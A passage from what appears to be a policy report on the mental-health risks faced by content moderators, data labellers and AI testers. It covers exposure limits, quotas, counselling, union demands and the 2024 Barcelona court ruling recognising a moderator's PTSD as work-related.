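Studies of these workers contain plenty of evidence about how people feel about the job but very little about how many become ill. Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring health when, in the summer of 2023, they asked their 67 participants to rate their sleep and say how often they had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts. Sleep averaged 3.5 out of 5, between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, at 2.6 out of 7. People who worked longer without a break slept worse, but the correlation was 0.43, so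 those hours accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in sleep.

These results are milder than most moderators' testimony, perhaps because of who took part. Technology companies and their vendors distributed the invitation, 52 of the 67 participants were full-time employees, and everyone had access to professional support. The sample included no freelancers from task platforms. The survey included no diagnoses and did not follow people over time.

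It provides even less evidence about testers, because only nine of the participants did any red-teaming, and five of those also labelled data or moderated. Eight of the nine saw hate speech, compared with 78 per cent of the whole sample, a difference of about one person. Five of the nine had used professional support, compared with 72 per cent overall, a difference of one or two people. The interviews with 22 workers, seven of whom did red-teaming, are more useful because they show that an assessor should ask about guilt over prompts, intrusive thoughts after work, and a habit of looking for danger.

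Pendse and colleagues collected no new health data. They cite Zhang and colleagues and press accounts as proof that testers are experiencing traumatic distress. Some evidently are, but these sources can't show whether such distress is typical. The paper also misreports the first Middlesex survey by treating every moderator outside the healthy range as having moderate to severe distress. Pendse and colleagues do acknowledge that Anthropic's testers felt positively about the work when the company measured their wellbeing.

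The proposals for supporting AI testers come from other professions. Actors use routines to step out of a violent role, so a tester might keep a separate computer profile for attacks and log out of it when they finish. Social workers cope better with a varied caseload, so a manager might alternate red-teaming with ordinary security work. Testers at different companies could also talk about how the work felt without revealing the faults they had found, although they should check their non-disclosure agreements first. These ideas are sensible, but success among actors and social workers doesn't show that they prevent illness in AI testers.

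Research on crowdworkers, who take small tasks from online platforms, mainly concerns consent. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Yang and colleagues held hour-long design sessions with 15 people who write tasks, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives, all in the United States or Britain. Few of the workers could recall a platform asking about their tolerance for sensitive content when they joined. One worker opened a task that showed a violent fight and only then realised that they never wanted to see anyone injured. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, Reddit and referrals and did not measure anyone's health, so the study can help improve warnings but cannot show that they prevent trauma.

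Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, though the shared authorship is no reason to distrust them.

### Analysts, associates and annotators

Neutral job titles are common in this work and reveal almost nothing about exposure. Seven of the 15 task writers in Qian and colleagues' study were data analysts who commissioned the material, while the analysts in Zhang and colleagues' workshops, where "content moderator/analyst" was a single role, reviewed it. One of the platform representatives was an "operations associate". The title "annotator" is no more informative, since BehanBox found that Indian data workers could be screening content for graphic images or cleaning a 500-row spreadsheet.

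The title "analyst" suggests no particular hazards, so an assessor may use a standard form for office work and check the chair and the screen. This mistake may be easier to correct than the one caused by a customer-service title, which suggests the wrong hazards, because an assessor who has no template for "AI analyst" has a reason to ask what the person does. These points are inferences, because nobody has compared the protection of annotators with different titles either.

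Contractors may have nobody whose job it is to ask, and AFP reports that most data labellers are freelancers or on short contracts, without employees' protections. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists mental health protections among the benefits they lack. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many remote workers in Europe and the United States are not paid for training, meetings or breaks. A contractor on those terms who needs ten minutes to recover from a description of child abuse loses pay for that time.

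Contractors may also be afraid to complain. AFP reports that almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helps train Google's Gemini, after several had complained about pay. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, but it could make a rater on a short contract fear losing work for complaining.

### A check before the project starts

The duties test relies on logs and queues, which don't exist before a project begins, but whoever commissions the work can still answer four questions in advance. What are workers likely to see, write or imagine? Does the task description include a warning? Can workers refuse without a penalty? Which named person will help someone who is distressed?

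Suppose a developer wants 300 crowdworkers to rate a chatbot's answers to health questions, and advertises for "AI response analysts" to "read and score short texts". A trial batch of 500 conversations contains five about suicide or self-harm.

| | As advertised | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Likely content | "Short texts" | About 1 conversation in 100 concerns suicide or self-harm |
| Warning | None, or "may contain sensitive content" | The topic, the rate, and the fact that some texts describe methods |
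| Refusal | Worker must finish the batch to get paid | Worker can skip any item, with no loss of pay or rating |
| Care | A link to a public helpline | A named counsellor, paid for by the developer, with hours and languages |

A platform executive who spoke to Qian and colleagues suggested giving odds of this kind. Such odds need explaining, because "1 in 100" sounds rarer than it is. If the conversations arrive at random, a rater who reads 40 a day has a one-in-three chance of reading at least one about suicide or self-harm on the first day, and an 87 per cent chance over five days. A trial that found no such conversations among the 500 would not prove that the task was safe, because the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 170. Adversarial testing has nothing to sample, so the developer should instead list the roles testers will play and the harms they will try to produce.

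Task writers worry that a detailed warning will drive people away. Some workers in the study said it would affect whether they took a task, and warnings are meant to let them make that choice. Others cared more about pay or whether a task was fun. The phrase "sensitive content" is too vague; one task writer took it to mean private information about the workers. According to social media research cited by Qian and colleagues, a warning can also make people with past trauma more anxious, so it should name the topic without describing the worst example.

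The right to refuse has to continue after a task has started, because people don't always know their limits. One worker found part of a task too stressful but "had no option than to complete it". Several workers wanted partial pay for what they had done before stopping, and at least one task writer was willing to give it. The same platform executive proposed that anyone who declined a harmful question could answer five harmless ones for the same money. One harmless question would be fairer, because having to answer five still penalises workers for refusing.

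Higher pay is harder to judge. One worker had done such tasks for about $12.50 an hour, and some wanted between $30 and $50. Paying more recognises the burden, but it also makes the task harder to refuse, especially for workers who most need the income. One task writer suggested keeping the higher rate secret, but workers would then be agreeing to a job without knowing what it paid. It would be better to publish the rate and pay it for skipped items too.

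A helpline number alone is a weak answer to the last question. A worker in the study said "nobody's gonna call the number" and thought that whoever set the task should provide the help. Such help is possible, as one of the three platforms had given workers access to mental health professionals during a red-teaming project. If a developer can't name anyone to provide it, the developer should change the project before recruiting. Qian and colleagues accept that some of this work should not go to crowdworkers, and material showing child sexual abuse is an obvious candidate.

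## Setting breaks, exposure limits and counselling

An employer who knows what each queue contains can start to protect the people who work on it. European safety law puts removing a hazard ahead of helping individuals cope with it. An employer should therefore first try to reduce the distressing material workers see, then limit the time they spend on it, and finally rely on breaks, training and counselling. When workers complain, companies mostly reply by describing the counselling they offer.

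### What unions ask for and what Google expects

The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators makes the most detailed demands, in eight protocols it wrote with UNI Global Union. Google has its own wellness standards for the outsourcing firms that moderate content for it. Parts of the two documents are so similar that one was probably based in part on the other.

| Union protocol | What it asks for | Google's standards |
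|---|---|---|
| 1. Exposure limits | One hour a day and five a week of the worst ("egregious") material; blurring, greyscale or excerpts; penalty-free moves to another queue | Five hours a day of sensitive moderation; penalty-free requests to opt out |
| 2. Productivity targets | None for egregious material; a right to challenge decisions made by software | No rule on quotas, but using breaks should not lower ratings |
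| 3. Training | Before any sensitive work, then yearly, in paid hours; managers within two weeks of starting | Before any sensitive work, with refreshers; managers within two weeks of starting |
| 4. Counselling | At least 45 minutes a month with an independent therapist; support for 24 months after the contract | Sessions of at least 45 minutes, available on every shift; support for six months after leaving |
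| 5. Secure jobs | Permanent contracts and a living wage | Nothing specific |
| 6. Safety committees | Members elected by the workers | A yearly survey and anonymous feedback |
| 7. Migrant workers | Contracts in their own language, independent housing, permits not tied to one employer | Nothing specific |
| 8. Union rights | Recognition and collective bargaining | Nothing specific |

Google's suppliers must also follow a separate code of conduct, which may fill some of the gaps. The bigger difference is in enforcement. Google makes suppliers "solely responsible" for running the work safely and reviews them periodically, while the unions want workers to do the checking through committees and bargaining. This is already happening in parts of Teleperformance, which signed a global agreement with UNI in 2022 and whose moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement.

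Google's standards apply to anyone who does sensitive moderation, whatever their job title, so they should cover a customer service representative who reviews violent posts. But a supplier that builds its list of moderators from job titles could leave that person off. Suppliers also decide whether to include support staff such as quality analysts and trainers. There is no documented case of a title excluding someone from these standards.

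### Showing people less

Automatic filtering is the best protection when it works, because nobody has to see the content. TBIJ's *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025) reports TikTok's claim that automated technology removes 80 per cent of the content that breaks its rules. Hate speech has been harder to automate. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report, which shows that 99.75 per cent of the hateful posts X removed needed a human moderator. Better models have probably taken over some of that work since.

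A filter doesn't help the remaining moderators if the employer cuts staff by the same proportion. If a filter catches four-fifths of violent videos and the firm dismisses four-fifths of its moderators, those who stay each see as many violent videos as before. TBIJ reported in November 2024 that more than 100 of TikTok's British safety jobs were at risk. Filters also need labelled examples, so some of the exposure moves to annotators.

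Software can soften the images that people still have to review. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), partial blurring reduced viewers' negative feelings by about 26 per cent on average, and 103 of the 107 participants could still tell what the image showed. With a filter that made photographs look like paintings, only 87 could describe the image, and some participants found the vagueness itself disturbing. In earlier experiments summarised by Park and colleagues, greyscale and blurring improved people's emotional reactions without reducing accuracy. Letting moderators uncover only the parts they needed reduced distress further.

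Text is harder to soften because the harm is in its meaning. Park and colleagues built a tool, HateBuffer, that hides which group a comment attacks and rewrites the insults more mildly. Moderators can click to see the original. Eighty people, in four groups of about 20, acted as moderators for a fictional news site, some with the tool and some without. All the groups were about equally accurate, and people who used the tool said it gave them time to prepare for what they would read. But their mood and fatigue were no better than the control group's. With such small groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It still suggests that an employer shouldn't treat workers' approval of a tool as proof that it protects them.

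At work, a wrong label can also cost someone a bonus, so some moderators switch off blurring. One former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a tool that greyed out parts of images made her miss violations. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025), a paper on designing moderation software, advises making such features optional and fast, because moderators won't use clumsy ones. But if lifting a blur adds even two seconds to each of 600 items a day, that takes 20 minutes. An employer who wants moderators to use the tool has to lower their targets to allow for that time.

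OSHwiki also recommends muting videos automatically and making preview windows smaller. Both are cheap and sensible, though it cites no trials of either.

### Limits on exposure

A cap on hours is meant to stop anyone from seeing a harmful amount of disturbing material, and rotation gives people time on milder work. Google's five-hour cap covers all sensitive moderation, while the unions' one-hour cap covers only the worst material. The two limits are closer than they look, because a moderator could spend five hours on a sensitive queue and see one hour of the worst material.

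Neither figure comes from a trial. UNI bases its limit on practice in the emergency services, where some Canadian departments move staff out of homicide or child abuse units after a set time. That is a good precedent for rotation, but it doesn't show that one hour a day is the right limit. Gauthier and colleagues also recommend daily limits, although hours of exposure did not predict illness in their international survey. The moderators in that survey averaged three hours a day on distressing material, well within Google's five-hour cap. About a quarter of them scored above the cut-off for PTSD, which makes it hard to call the cap safe.

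A cap also spreads exposure without reducing the total. In the earlier example, a site with 100 moderators sends all 2,000 of its daily distressing items to ten specialists. At 50 seconds an item, that is nearly 28 hours of work a day. Six people could do it under Google's cap, so the site, with ten, already complies. If all the items counted as egregious, the unions' cap would require 28 people.

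How harm builds up determines whether it is better for 28 people to see an hour of this material a day or for ten to see nearly three. At the company Spence and DeMarco surveyed, moderators who saw distressing material daily were the most distressed, while those who saw it weekly were about as well as those who rarely did. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an hour every day could put more people at risk. The site might do better to give all 100 moderators one session of about 83 minutes a week, which the unions' daily limit would forbid. One survey is too little to settle this, but a firm could compare the two schedules.

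Limits also fail when workers lose income by using them. Two moderators told UNI that their platform let them switch off egregious content, but that they then received few or no tasks and no pay for the time. Google's standards avoid this by requiring suppliers to pay for the full shift even when a moderator reaches the exposure limit.

### Breaks and quotas

A break gives people time to recover only if they don't have to make up the work afterwards. Suppose a moderator has a quota of 600 items, five per cent of them distressing, in 7.5 hours of working time, and the employer adds a one-hour wellness break.

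| | No break | Break, same quota | Break, lower quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the queue | 7.5 hours | 6.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Items | 600 | 600 | 520 |
| Time per item | 45 seconds | 39 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Distressing items | 30 | 30 | 26 |

If a moderator gets a break but keeps the same quota, they see just as much distressing material and have less time for each item. The break reduces exposure only if the quota falls too, in this case to 520. Moderators in India have even less time per item, since the University of Queensland reports quotas there of about 1,500 items in eight hours. An hour's break would leave them less than 17 seconds per item unless the quota fell to about 1,310.

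Employers have a financial reason not to lower the quota. A site with 100 moderators would need about 15 more to clear the same queue at 520 items each. If the client won't pay for them, the outsourcing firm has to cover the cost itself or offer a break that moderators don't get in practice.

Moderators in several countries describe the second outcome. One told the news site Context that a team leader asks where people are if they don't return to their computers, and reminds them of the queue. Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'* also reports that some workers think the psychological support is just for show. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of Equidem's report, says some supervisors threatened people who took more than an hour and a half of well-being breaks a week, or 18 minutes a day. In Europe, the Business & Human Rights Resource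 Centre wrote to four outsourcing firms about allegations that targets made it impossible to take enough breaks.

A worker who spends 45 seconds on each item handles about 13 fewer items for every ten minutes of break, so a fixed quota limits even the "unlimited" breaks that Telus says it offers. Google's rule that breaks should not lower ratings has a similar weakness. If a supplier rates people on items per day, breaks lower their ratings even when no manager decides to penalise them. The simplest solution is for the software to reduce the day's quota whenever someone takes a break.

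Bonuses make this more urgent. TBIJ found that they could make up a quarter of a moderator's pay, but Altiorem reports that one worker in Ghana depended on them for 72 per cent of his income. Someone in his position can't afford to miss a target. According to Altiorem, Equidem's report on workers for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT recommends capping performance bonuses at 25 per cent of total pay.

The unions want no quota for egregious material. They point out that emergency dispatchers in the United States and Germany have no productivity targets when they return to work after a critical incident. A client can still plan without targets by using the average time an item takes to estimate how many people a queue needs, without holding each person to that average.

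*Wellbeing-Centered UX* suggests automatic break reminders triggered by how long moderators have been exposed or how severe the material was, so that they don't have to judge for themselves when to stop. Such reminders would suit the work better than the hourly screen pauses in Spain's contact-centre agreement.

There is less agreement about what people should do during a break. In one experiment Park and colleagues describe, videos of landscapes and baby animals improved the mood of people labelling footage of car accidents. In another, similar pictures did not help people moderating sexist and racist text. It seems more useful to let moderators choose, which some in Africa could not do. One told Abdelkadir and colleagues that their employer blocked YouTube and other sites on work computers even during breaks.

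### Training workers and supervisors

Good training covers what moderators will see, which reactions are normal and how to get help. Supervisors need to recognise signs of distress such as irritability, absence or emotional numbness, and respond without punishing anyone. Adequate training was associated with fewer complaints about mental health in UNI's survey, though this doesn't prove that the training was the cause.

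Training won't achieve much if a supervisor's main job is to clear the queue. A TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that the client always emphasised wellness during policy training, but that once the job began it was "just working, working, working".

TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, has studied its own resilience training over a longer period. The programme teaches practical skills, such as ways to calm the nervous system, during paid shift time. It also includes role play, music and purposeful games. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators who were offered the programme. All six researchers work for TaskUs, though they say they did not manage the programme or the moderators. Attendance was 80 to 90 per cent.

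The moderators completed questionnaires in their first three months at the company and again after five to ten months. Only 131 did so a third time, after 11 to 16 months. The table shows how their average scores changed.

| | First survey | Last survey | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 21.2 | No |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 18.0 | Yes, worse |
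| Satisfaction from helping people (10–50) | 45.2 | 43.6 | Yes, worse |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 34.9 | Yes, worse |

The changes were small, and average traumatic stress stayed in the questionnaire's low range. Savio and colleagues also found no significant rise in general stress from one survey to the next, but nobody answered those questions in both the first and last surveys. They interpret the stable trauma scores as a sign that the programme protects people.

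That may be true, but the study can't show it because there was no control group. Moderators without the training might have done just as well. Savio and colleagues argue that withholding support from people known to be at risk would be unethical. They suggest comparing different versions of the programme instead, which would be a fair solution.

Drop-out is also a problem. Of the original 311 moderators, 180 did not complete the last survey. Some had joined too late, while others had left or chosen not to answer, and the researchers don't know how many fell into each group. The published averages imply that these 180 were already slightly more burned out at the middle survey, with an average score of about 19.4, compared with 17.7 for those who went on to complete the last one. The sample also includes only people who completed the middle survey, so it leaves out anyone who quit in the first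 few months.

TaskUs collected data for 18 months, so this is usually called an 18-month study, but the 131 people who completed all three surveys had an average of about 11 months between their first and last. The results are a reason to test the programme properly, but they aren't evidence that an employer can rely on training while leaving exposure and quotas unchanged.

### Testing applicants for resilience

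TaskUs also tries to prevent harm by choosing people who seem likely to cope. Applicants fill in a screening questionnaire, CARES, rating how far they agree with 67 statements such as "It is easy for me to let go of worrisome thoughts". Torralba and colleagues, most of whom worked for TaskUs, developed it in three rounds with 4,839 applicants, nearly all in the Philippines. The scores matched reasonably well with those from established questionnaires on resilience and worry.

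But nobody followed the applicants into the job to see who became ill. Torralba and colleagues write that the questionnaire needs evidence that it predicts later outcomes before employers use it for hiring. Savio and colleagues report that TaskUs hires all its moderators with the help of a screener, and cite only the CARES study in support. TaskUs may have further evidence that it hasn't published. If the screening works, it could explain some of the good scores in the resilience study.

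Even a fairly accurate test would make many mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would become ill in the job. A test that correctly flags 70 of them and wrongly flags a fifth of the other 900 would reject 250 people, 180 of whom would have stayed well. Of the 750 who passed, 30 would still become ill. These figures are invented, because nobody knows how accurate CARES is. It could also be less accurate in real hiring than in research, because people who need a job have good reason to claim that they never worry. In the study, TaskUs told applicants that their answers would not affect their chances of being hired.

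The greater danger is that screening makes illness look like the worker's fault. A firm could tell the 30 people who passed and then became ill that they had seemed resilient enough, or that they should have answered more honestly. Neither response would reduce their exposure to the material, and an employer that has screened its staff may also feel less need to limit that exposure.

Some moderators want employers to ask about mental health before hiring. Workers told Abdelkadir and colleagues they worried that people with past trauma were taking the job without knowing what it involved. An honest job description and a confidential conversation with a clinician would address this worry, provided the clinician reported nothing to the recruiter and the applicant decided whether to take the job.

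UNI and Google want workers to sign a statement that they understand the support available. An employer should treat the signature as a record that the worker received this information, not as acceptance of the risk of PTSD, which some workers sign forms to give.

### Counselling that workers can trust

Counselling is meant to catch problems early and help people who are already struggling. It is unclear how well it does this for moderators. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 61 per cent said the wellbeing service made them feel valued or heard, but all 15 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed in Africa found their employers' programmes unhelpful. The services may have differed that much, but people can feel heard without getting better, and 15 interviews can't show how common bad counselling is.

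The most serious complaint in the African interviews was that counsellors passed on what people told them. One moderator said whatever workers shared reached managers and colleagues. Another had heard of a colleague who stopped discussing private matters after a leak. Abdelkadir and colleagues did not check these incidents with the employers, but believing that counsellors break confidences is enough to keep people away from counselling. A moderator elsewhere told UNI that the therapist "is only there to assess if we're still fit to work".

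The unions want companies to pay for independent therapists who work through the union or under its joint management. Google asks suppliers to keep counselling confidential and to appoint someone other than the counsellor to manage the wellness programme. OSHwiki recommends separating counselling from performance reviews and disciplinary procedures. Workers would probably find the unions' version easiest to trust, but a site without a union would need another independent body.

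Some counsellors also don't seem to know how to treat trauma. One moderator in Africa described being in pain while counsellors asked about plans for the future. The same moderator described a painful session in which a therapist asked which part of a graphic image was worst, which meant picturing it again. Specialists do sometimes ask patients to revisit traumatic memories, but as part of planned treatment. A Honduran moderator for the dating app Grindr told TBIJ that his counsellors asked the same questions each time and suggested taking a deep breath or asking for a day off.

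Group activities can be just as poorly suited to the problem. Moderators in Africa described games that people under stress did not want to play, and team-building events at weekends. One said his employer had started making the events compulsory and threatened to deduct the cost from absentees' pay. Peer support, by contrast, lets moderators talk to people who know the material. UNI and Google both want peer support groups to be able to meet at least monthly.

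Access to counselling also depends on the number of counsellors. A moderator in Abdelkadir and colleagues' study worked at a site with at most two therapists for more than 200 people on a shift. She calculated that they could see 42 people a day in 20-minute sessions. In 45-minute sessions, they could see 18. Giving 200 people the unions' minimum of one 45-minute session a month would take about 150 hours, roughly half the time two therapists have available. Weekly sessions would need four or five therapists. The unions' minimum is therefore modest, and a firm could meet it while leaving seriously ill workers with far too little care.

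Companies reject much of the criticism. In a reply about Ghana reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Teleperformance told TBIJ that fully licensed psychologists staff its wellbeing programme. PartnerHero, the Honduran moderator's employer, said it was committed to its employees' welfare. Sama called allegations about its Kenyan site "disappointing and inaccurate" and said it invested heavily in wellness programmes, according to TBIJ (2025).

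Equidem published replies from Meta, OpenAI and Scale AI alongside its report. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said it requires contractors to provide 24-hour on-site support from trained practitioners, and OpenAI said it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them.

Meta's statement and the workers' complaints could both be true. A contractor can have a trained practitioner on site around the clock and still have too few practitioners for everyone, or employ ones whom moderators don't trust. To judge these programmes, a client would need to know how long moderators wait, how many return after a first session and whether their symptoms improve. The replies, as reported, include none of this information.

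Counsellors can also tell an employer what is making people ill, as long as they don't identify anyone. Some counsellors in Africa passed on workers' concerns about conditions, but moderators said management did not act on them. If many people on one queue report nightmares, changing the queue is better than offering more counselling.

### Care after the job ends

Moderators may need help long after they leave. Some former moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that the effects grew worse after they left. The unions' 24 months of support would cover someone who becomes ill a year after leaving, while Google's six months would not. No study shows how long support should last, but ending it before many people realise they need it makes little sense.

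Support also has to reach people where they live. Many moderators in Kenya came from other countries and later went home. Pauline, a former Facebook moderator, returned to South Africa with a therapist's Kenyan phone number and no money for international calls. Her employer could say it offered care after her contract ended, but she couldn't use it. For someone like her, an employer would need to pay for a counsellor in South Africa or at least have the therapist call her.

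## Proving that an illness came from the work

A moderator who becomes too ill to work can claim compensation, but usually has to prove that the job caused the illness. The most detailed ruling comes from Barcelona, where a moderator won against an employer that had started as a call-centre service. His job title was accurate, and the employer's own paperwork supported his claim. In the United States, Facebook settled with its moderators before trial. The other cases, in Ireland, Kenya, Ghana and Spain, consist mainly of allegations.

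### What a claimant has to show

A worker can usually claim in two ways. They can ask an insurer or a social security fund for benefits, normally without proving that the employer did anything wrong. Or they can sue for damages, which may be much higher, but most suits succeed only if the employer or the client was at fault.

| What the worker must show | Records that help | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
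| Exposure | Queue assignments, tool logs, training material, colleagues' testimony | The client holds the logs, or the employer has deleted them |
| Diagnosis | Clinical notes, a diagnostic interview | The worker has only a questionnaire score |
| Cause | Dated symptoms, earlier medical records, notes of what the nightmares are about | Earlier illness, or trouble outside work |
| Fault, in most suits for damages | Risk assessments, complaints, records of breaks and staffing | The employer took some precautions |

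Cause is usually the hardest part to prove. Suppose Marta, the moderator from the earlier example, had counselling for anxiety as a student and separated from her husband last year. She developed PTSD after a year of watching violent videos. If the law requires her job to have contributed substantially to the illness, she has a good case. If it requires the job to be the only cause, the employer's lawyer will want to see her student medical records for evidence of other causes.

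A doctor's note from the week a worker's symptoms began, recording that she watches killings at work, is more convincing than a report an expert writes for a trial three years later. But the note won't be much use if she tells the doctor only that she works in customer service.

### The Barcelona judgment

*Sentencia nº 13/2024*, a 2024 judgment of Barcelona's Labour Court No. 28 (Juzgado de lo Social nº 28), concerned a man born in 1997 who became a content moderator in September 2018. His employer, CCC Barcelona Digital Services, belonged to the Telus group. The court found that the firm had begun in 2018 as a call-centre service whose main activity was moderation. A company representative had told labour inspectors that 90 per cent of the staff were moderators.

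The man first sorted general content. The firm then moved him to a queue called "high priority", where he watched suicides, self-mutilation, torture and beheadings by terrorist groups. He had to watch each scene in full, several times, to make sure he was applying the right rule.

In May 2019 he went on sick leave with panic attacks and an intense fear of death. He shut himself in at home, woke during the night and had trouble swallowing. The leave lasted until February 2021, and the social security system at first treated it as an ordinary illness.

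In August 2020 he asked the national social security institute to reclassify his leave. Labour inspectors investigated, and in June 2022 the institute decided that the leave resulted from an accident at work, a category that in Spain can include illness. The employer then went to court to overturn the decision. He was a defendant in that case, which made him well known.

The court ruled for him in January 2024, nearly three and a half years after he had applied. Igartua Miró, a professor of labour law in Seville, calls the 22 months that the institute took excessive and warns that such delays may discourage others from applying (commentary, *Síndrome de burnout de moderador de contenidos en línea*, 2024).

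The employer first argued on procedural grounds that the institute had not told it about the case, had not given proper reasons and had missed its deadline. The judge rejected all three arguments. He accepted that there was no record of the employer being notified at the start, but it had since had access to the whole file and a full hearing.

The medical dispute was more serious. The employer's expert said that too much time had passed between the start of the job and the sick leave. He counted "almost 9 months", but it was about seven and a half by the dates in the judgment. His argument was weak because nobody claimed that a single video had made the man ill. The man had watched such material repeatedly, and the harm could have built up.

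The expert also pointed out that the man had needed psychological help at sixteen, and that a record from February 2019 listed an anxiety syndrome with agoraphobia in his medical history. This evidence was harder to rebut. He had been at the firm for more than four months by then, so the anxiety could have begun there, but the wording suggests an older problem.

The employer's last medical argument, based on the firm's accident record, was circular. The firm had recorded 22 workplace accidents in 2019, all falls, knocks or strains, and none psychological. The man's leave had begun that year, but it wasn't among the 22 because the system had classed it as an ordinary illness. A firm's accident record will never show moderators' breakdowns if they are all classed this way.

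On the other side, a forensic psychiatrist and a psychologist concluded that the man met the criteria for PTSD. Their report described his work as the only trigger and confusingly equated his condition with burnout. His psychiatrist in the public health system had also diagnosed a panic disorder and a severe obsessive disorder. The public clinic's notes were probably more persuasive than the report, because staff had already recorded the great emotional impact of his recent work in February 2020, six months before he applied for reclassification.

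The judge accepted the conclusions of the man's experts, except their view that he was permanently unfit for any work, which was not at issue in this case. He found that the videos could cause such an illness and that nothing outside work appeared to have caused it. He gave only brief reasons. He noted that the employer had not named any other cause in its claim, but he didn't explain why the earlier psychological care counted for so little, and a more sceptical court might have wanted that explanation. Igartua Miró welcomes the fact that a past visit to a psychologist did not prevent the judge from attributing the illness to work.

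### How the employer's records helped the worker

The employer had assessed the content moderator job in February 2019, before the man fell ill, and again in December 2020. According to the judge, both assessments showed that the high-priority material carried a psychosocial risk. A separate psychosocial assessment in September 2020 identified the pace of work, the workload and the need to hide emotions as further risks. The lawyer who later signed the employer's claim had given inspectors the February 2019 assessment.

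A job profile also listed the man under "High Priority + Live", with a warning that this queue could contain highly sensitive content. On its website, the Telus group called moderators unsung heroes whose wellbeing needed to come first. These written statements weakened any argument by the employer that the job couldn't have made him ill.

Other records showed that the employer had done little about the risk. It had not offered the man any health surveillance. Before hiring him, it had tested his English, Portuguese, logic and knowledge of Portuguese politics. It trained him for the post in January 2019, about four months after he started.

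The employer told inspectors that high-priority work was voluntary, that only 5 per cent of what people viewed was sensitive, and that psychologists were available around the clock. The manager of the wellness programme had no record of the man using it, though he admitted he knew many staff were on sick leave. None of this changed the result. If the 5 per cent was a site-wide average, it shows little about a queue set aside for the worst material. Whether the man had volunteered might matter to fault, but not to whether the videos made him ill.

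### What he won

Faus and Demony reported for Reuters, in *Spanish court rules Facebook moderator suffered work-related mental trauma*, that the ruling entitled the man to extra sick pay. The direct gain was probably small. In Spain, sick pay for an ordinary illness starts on the fourth day at 60 per cent of base pay and rises to 75 per cent on the twenty-first. After a work accident, the employer pays the first day in full, and sick pay is 75 per cent from the second. Over the man's 21 months of leave, the difference comes to about five days' pay.

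The reclassification mattered more for its possible consequences. The labour inspectors had proposed a fine for a serious breach of safety law and, if the illness turned out to be occupational, a surcharge on the man's benefits. The employer has to pay such a surcharge itself, at a rate of 30 to 50 per cent. On €15,000 of sick pay, that would be €4,500 to €7,500. The court wasn't asked to impose either penalty, so the judgment doesn't establish that the employer was legally at fault.

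The ruling also came from a court of first instance, so the employer could appeal it to the high court of Catalonia. Telus was disappointed by the decision, according to Reuters' *Spain* (2024). Other labour courts may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. A lawyer who wants to rely on the ruling should first check whether the high court has reviewed it.

### Why work had to be the only cause

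The man had to meet such a demanding test because his illness wasn't on Spain's list of occupational diseases. Such lists normally make claims easier, because a worker who has a listed disease and did the kind of work linked to it doesn't have to prove the connection from scratch.

Spain's list of occupational diseases, which dates from 2006, includes no illness caused by psychosocial risks. An unlisted illness can still count as an accident at work, but only if the worker proves that the job was its exclusive cause. Igartua Miró points out that most mental illnesses have several causes, so doctors can rarely certify that work was the only one. She favours a test of whether work was the predominant cause. Under that test, the Barcelona judge could have acknowledged the man's earlier anxiety and still ruled in his favour.

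European institutions have not agreed on a solution. In July 2022 the European Parliament asked for a binding minimum list of occupational diseases that would include work-related depression, burnout, anxiety and stress. The European Commission added none of these conditions in its new recommendation that November, and only asked governments to encourage research.

The ILO's list of occupational diseases, last revised in 2010, goes further by including PTSD by name without restricting it to soldiers, police officers or any other occupation. A second entry covers other mental disorders if they have an established direct link to risks at work. The Barcelona man's PTSD would come under the first entry, but his panic disorder would have to qualify under the second.

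The ILO list accompanies a recommendation, so workers can't claim benefits under it. Governments can use it as a model for their own lists or ignore it. A moderators' union could cite it when asking for a change in the law. The union should read any draft law carefully, because a national list that tied PTSD to named occupations could leave moderators out, as Minnesota's does.

### If the file had said "customer service"

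The Barcelona case does not establish that job titles decide claims, because nobody in it had a misleading title. It is suggestive because the employer had started as a call-centre service and the worker won with records that listed his job as content moderator, but what follows is inference.

If the same man had watched the same videos as a "customer service representative", his employer would have assessed the risks of a telephone job, and his job profile would have mentioned headsets and difficult callers. He would not have had the assessments of the moderator's post or the profile that put him on the high-priority queue. The inspectors concluded that his illness was occupational partly because the employer's own assessment showed that the moderator's post was risky. Without it, they would have had to find out about the videos in some other way.

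The man's illness could probably have been traced to his work. A former colleague confirmed in court that moderators had to watch videos in full, and said she had gone to the firm's safety service after she began having nightmares. An inspector who visited a site where nine in ten people moderated would also have noticed the moderation work. The risk of missing the link would be greater at a large call centre with 20 moderators on one floor, especially if the man had left and his colleagues were afraid to talk.

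The diagnosis would not have changed, as long as he told his doctors what work he did. Proving the cause would have been harder. The employer's expert could have argued that customer service doesn't normally lead to fear of death or flashbacks, so something else must have caused his illness.

Proving fault might have been easier. The breach the inspectors cited includes failing to carry out a proper risk assessment, and assessing headsets is plainly inadequate for a man whose work includes watching beheadings. A misleading title could therefore weaken a worker's claim for benefits but strengthen a later claim for damages, although a worker who is denied benefits may never have the money or energy to sue.

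The Barcelona man had to ask for his leave to be reclassified. A worker whose contract, payslip and sick note all make the job look like telephone work may never realise this is possible, and workers who never ask don't appear in any judgment.

### The American settlement

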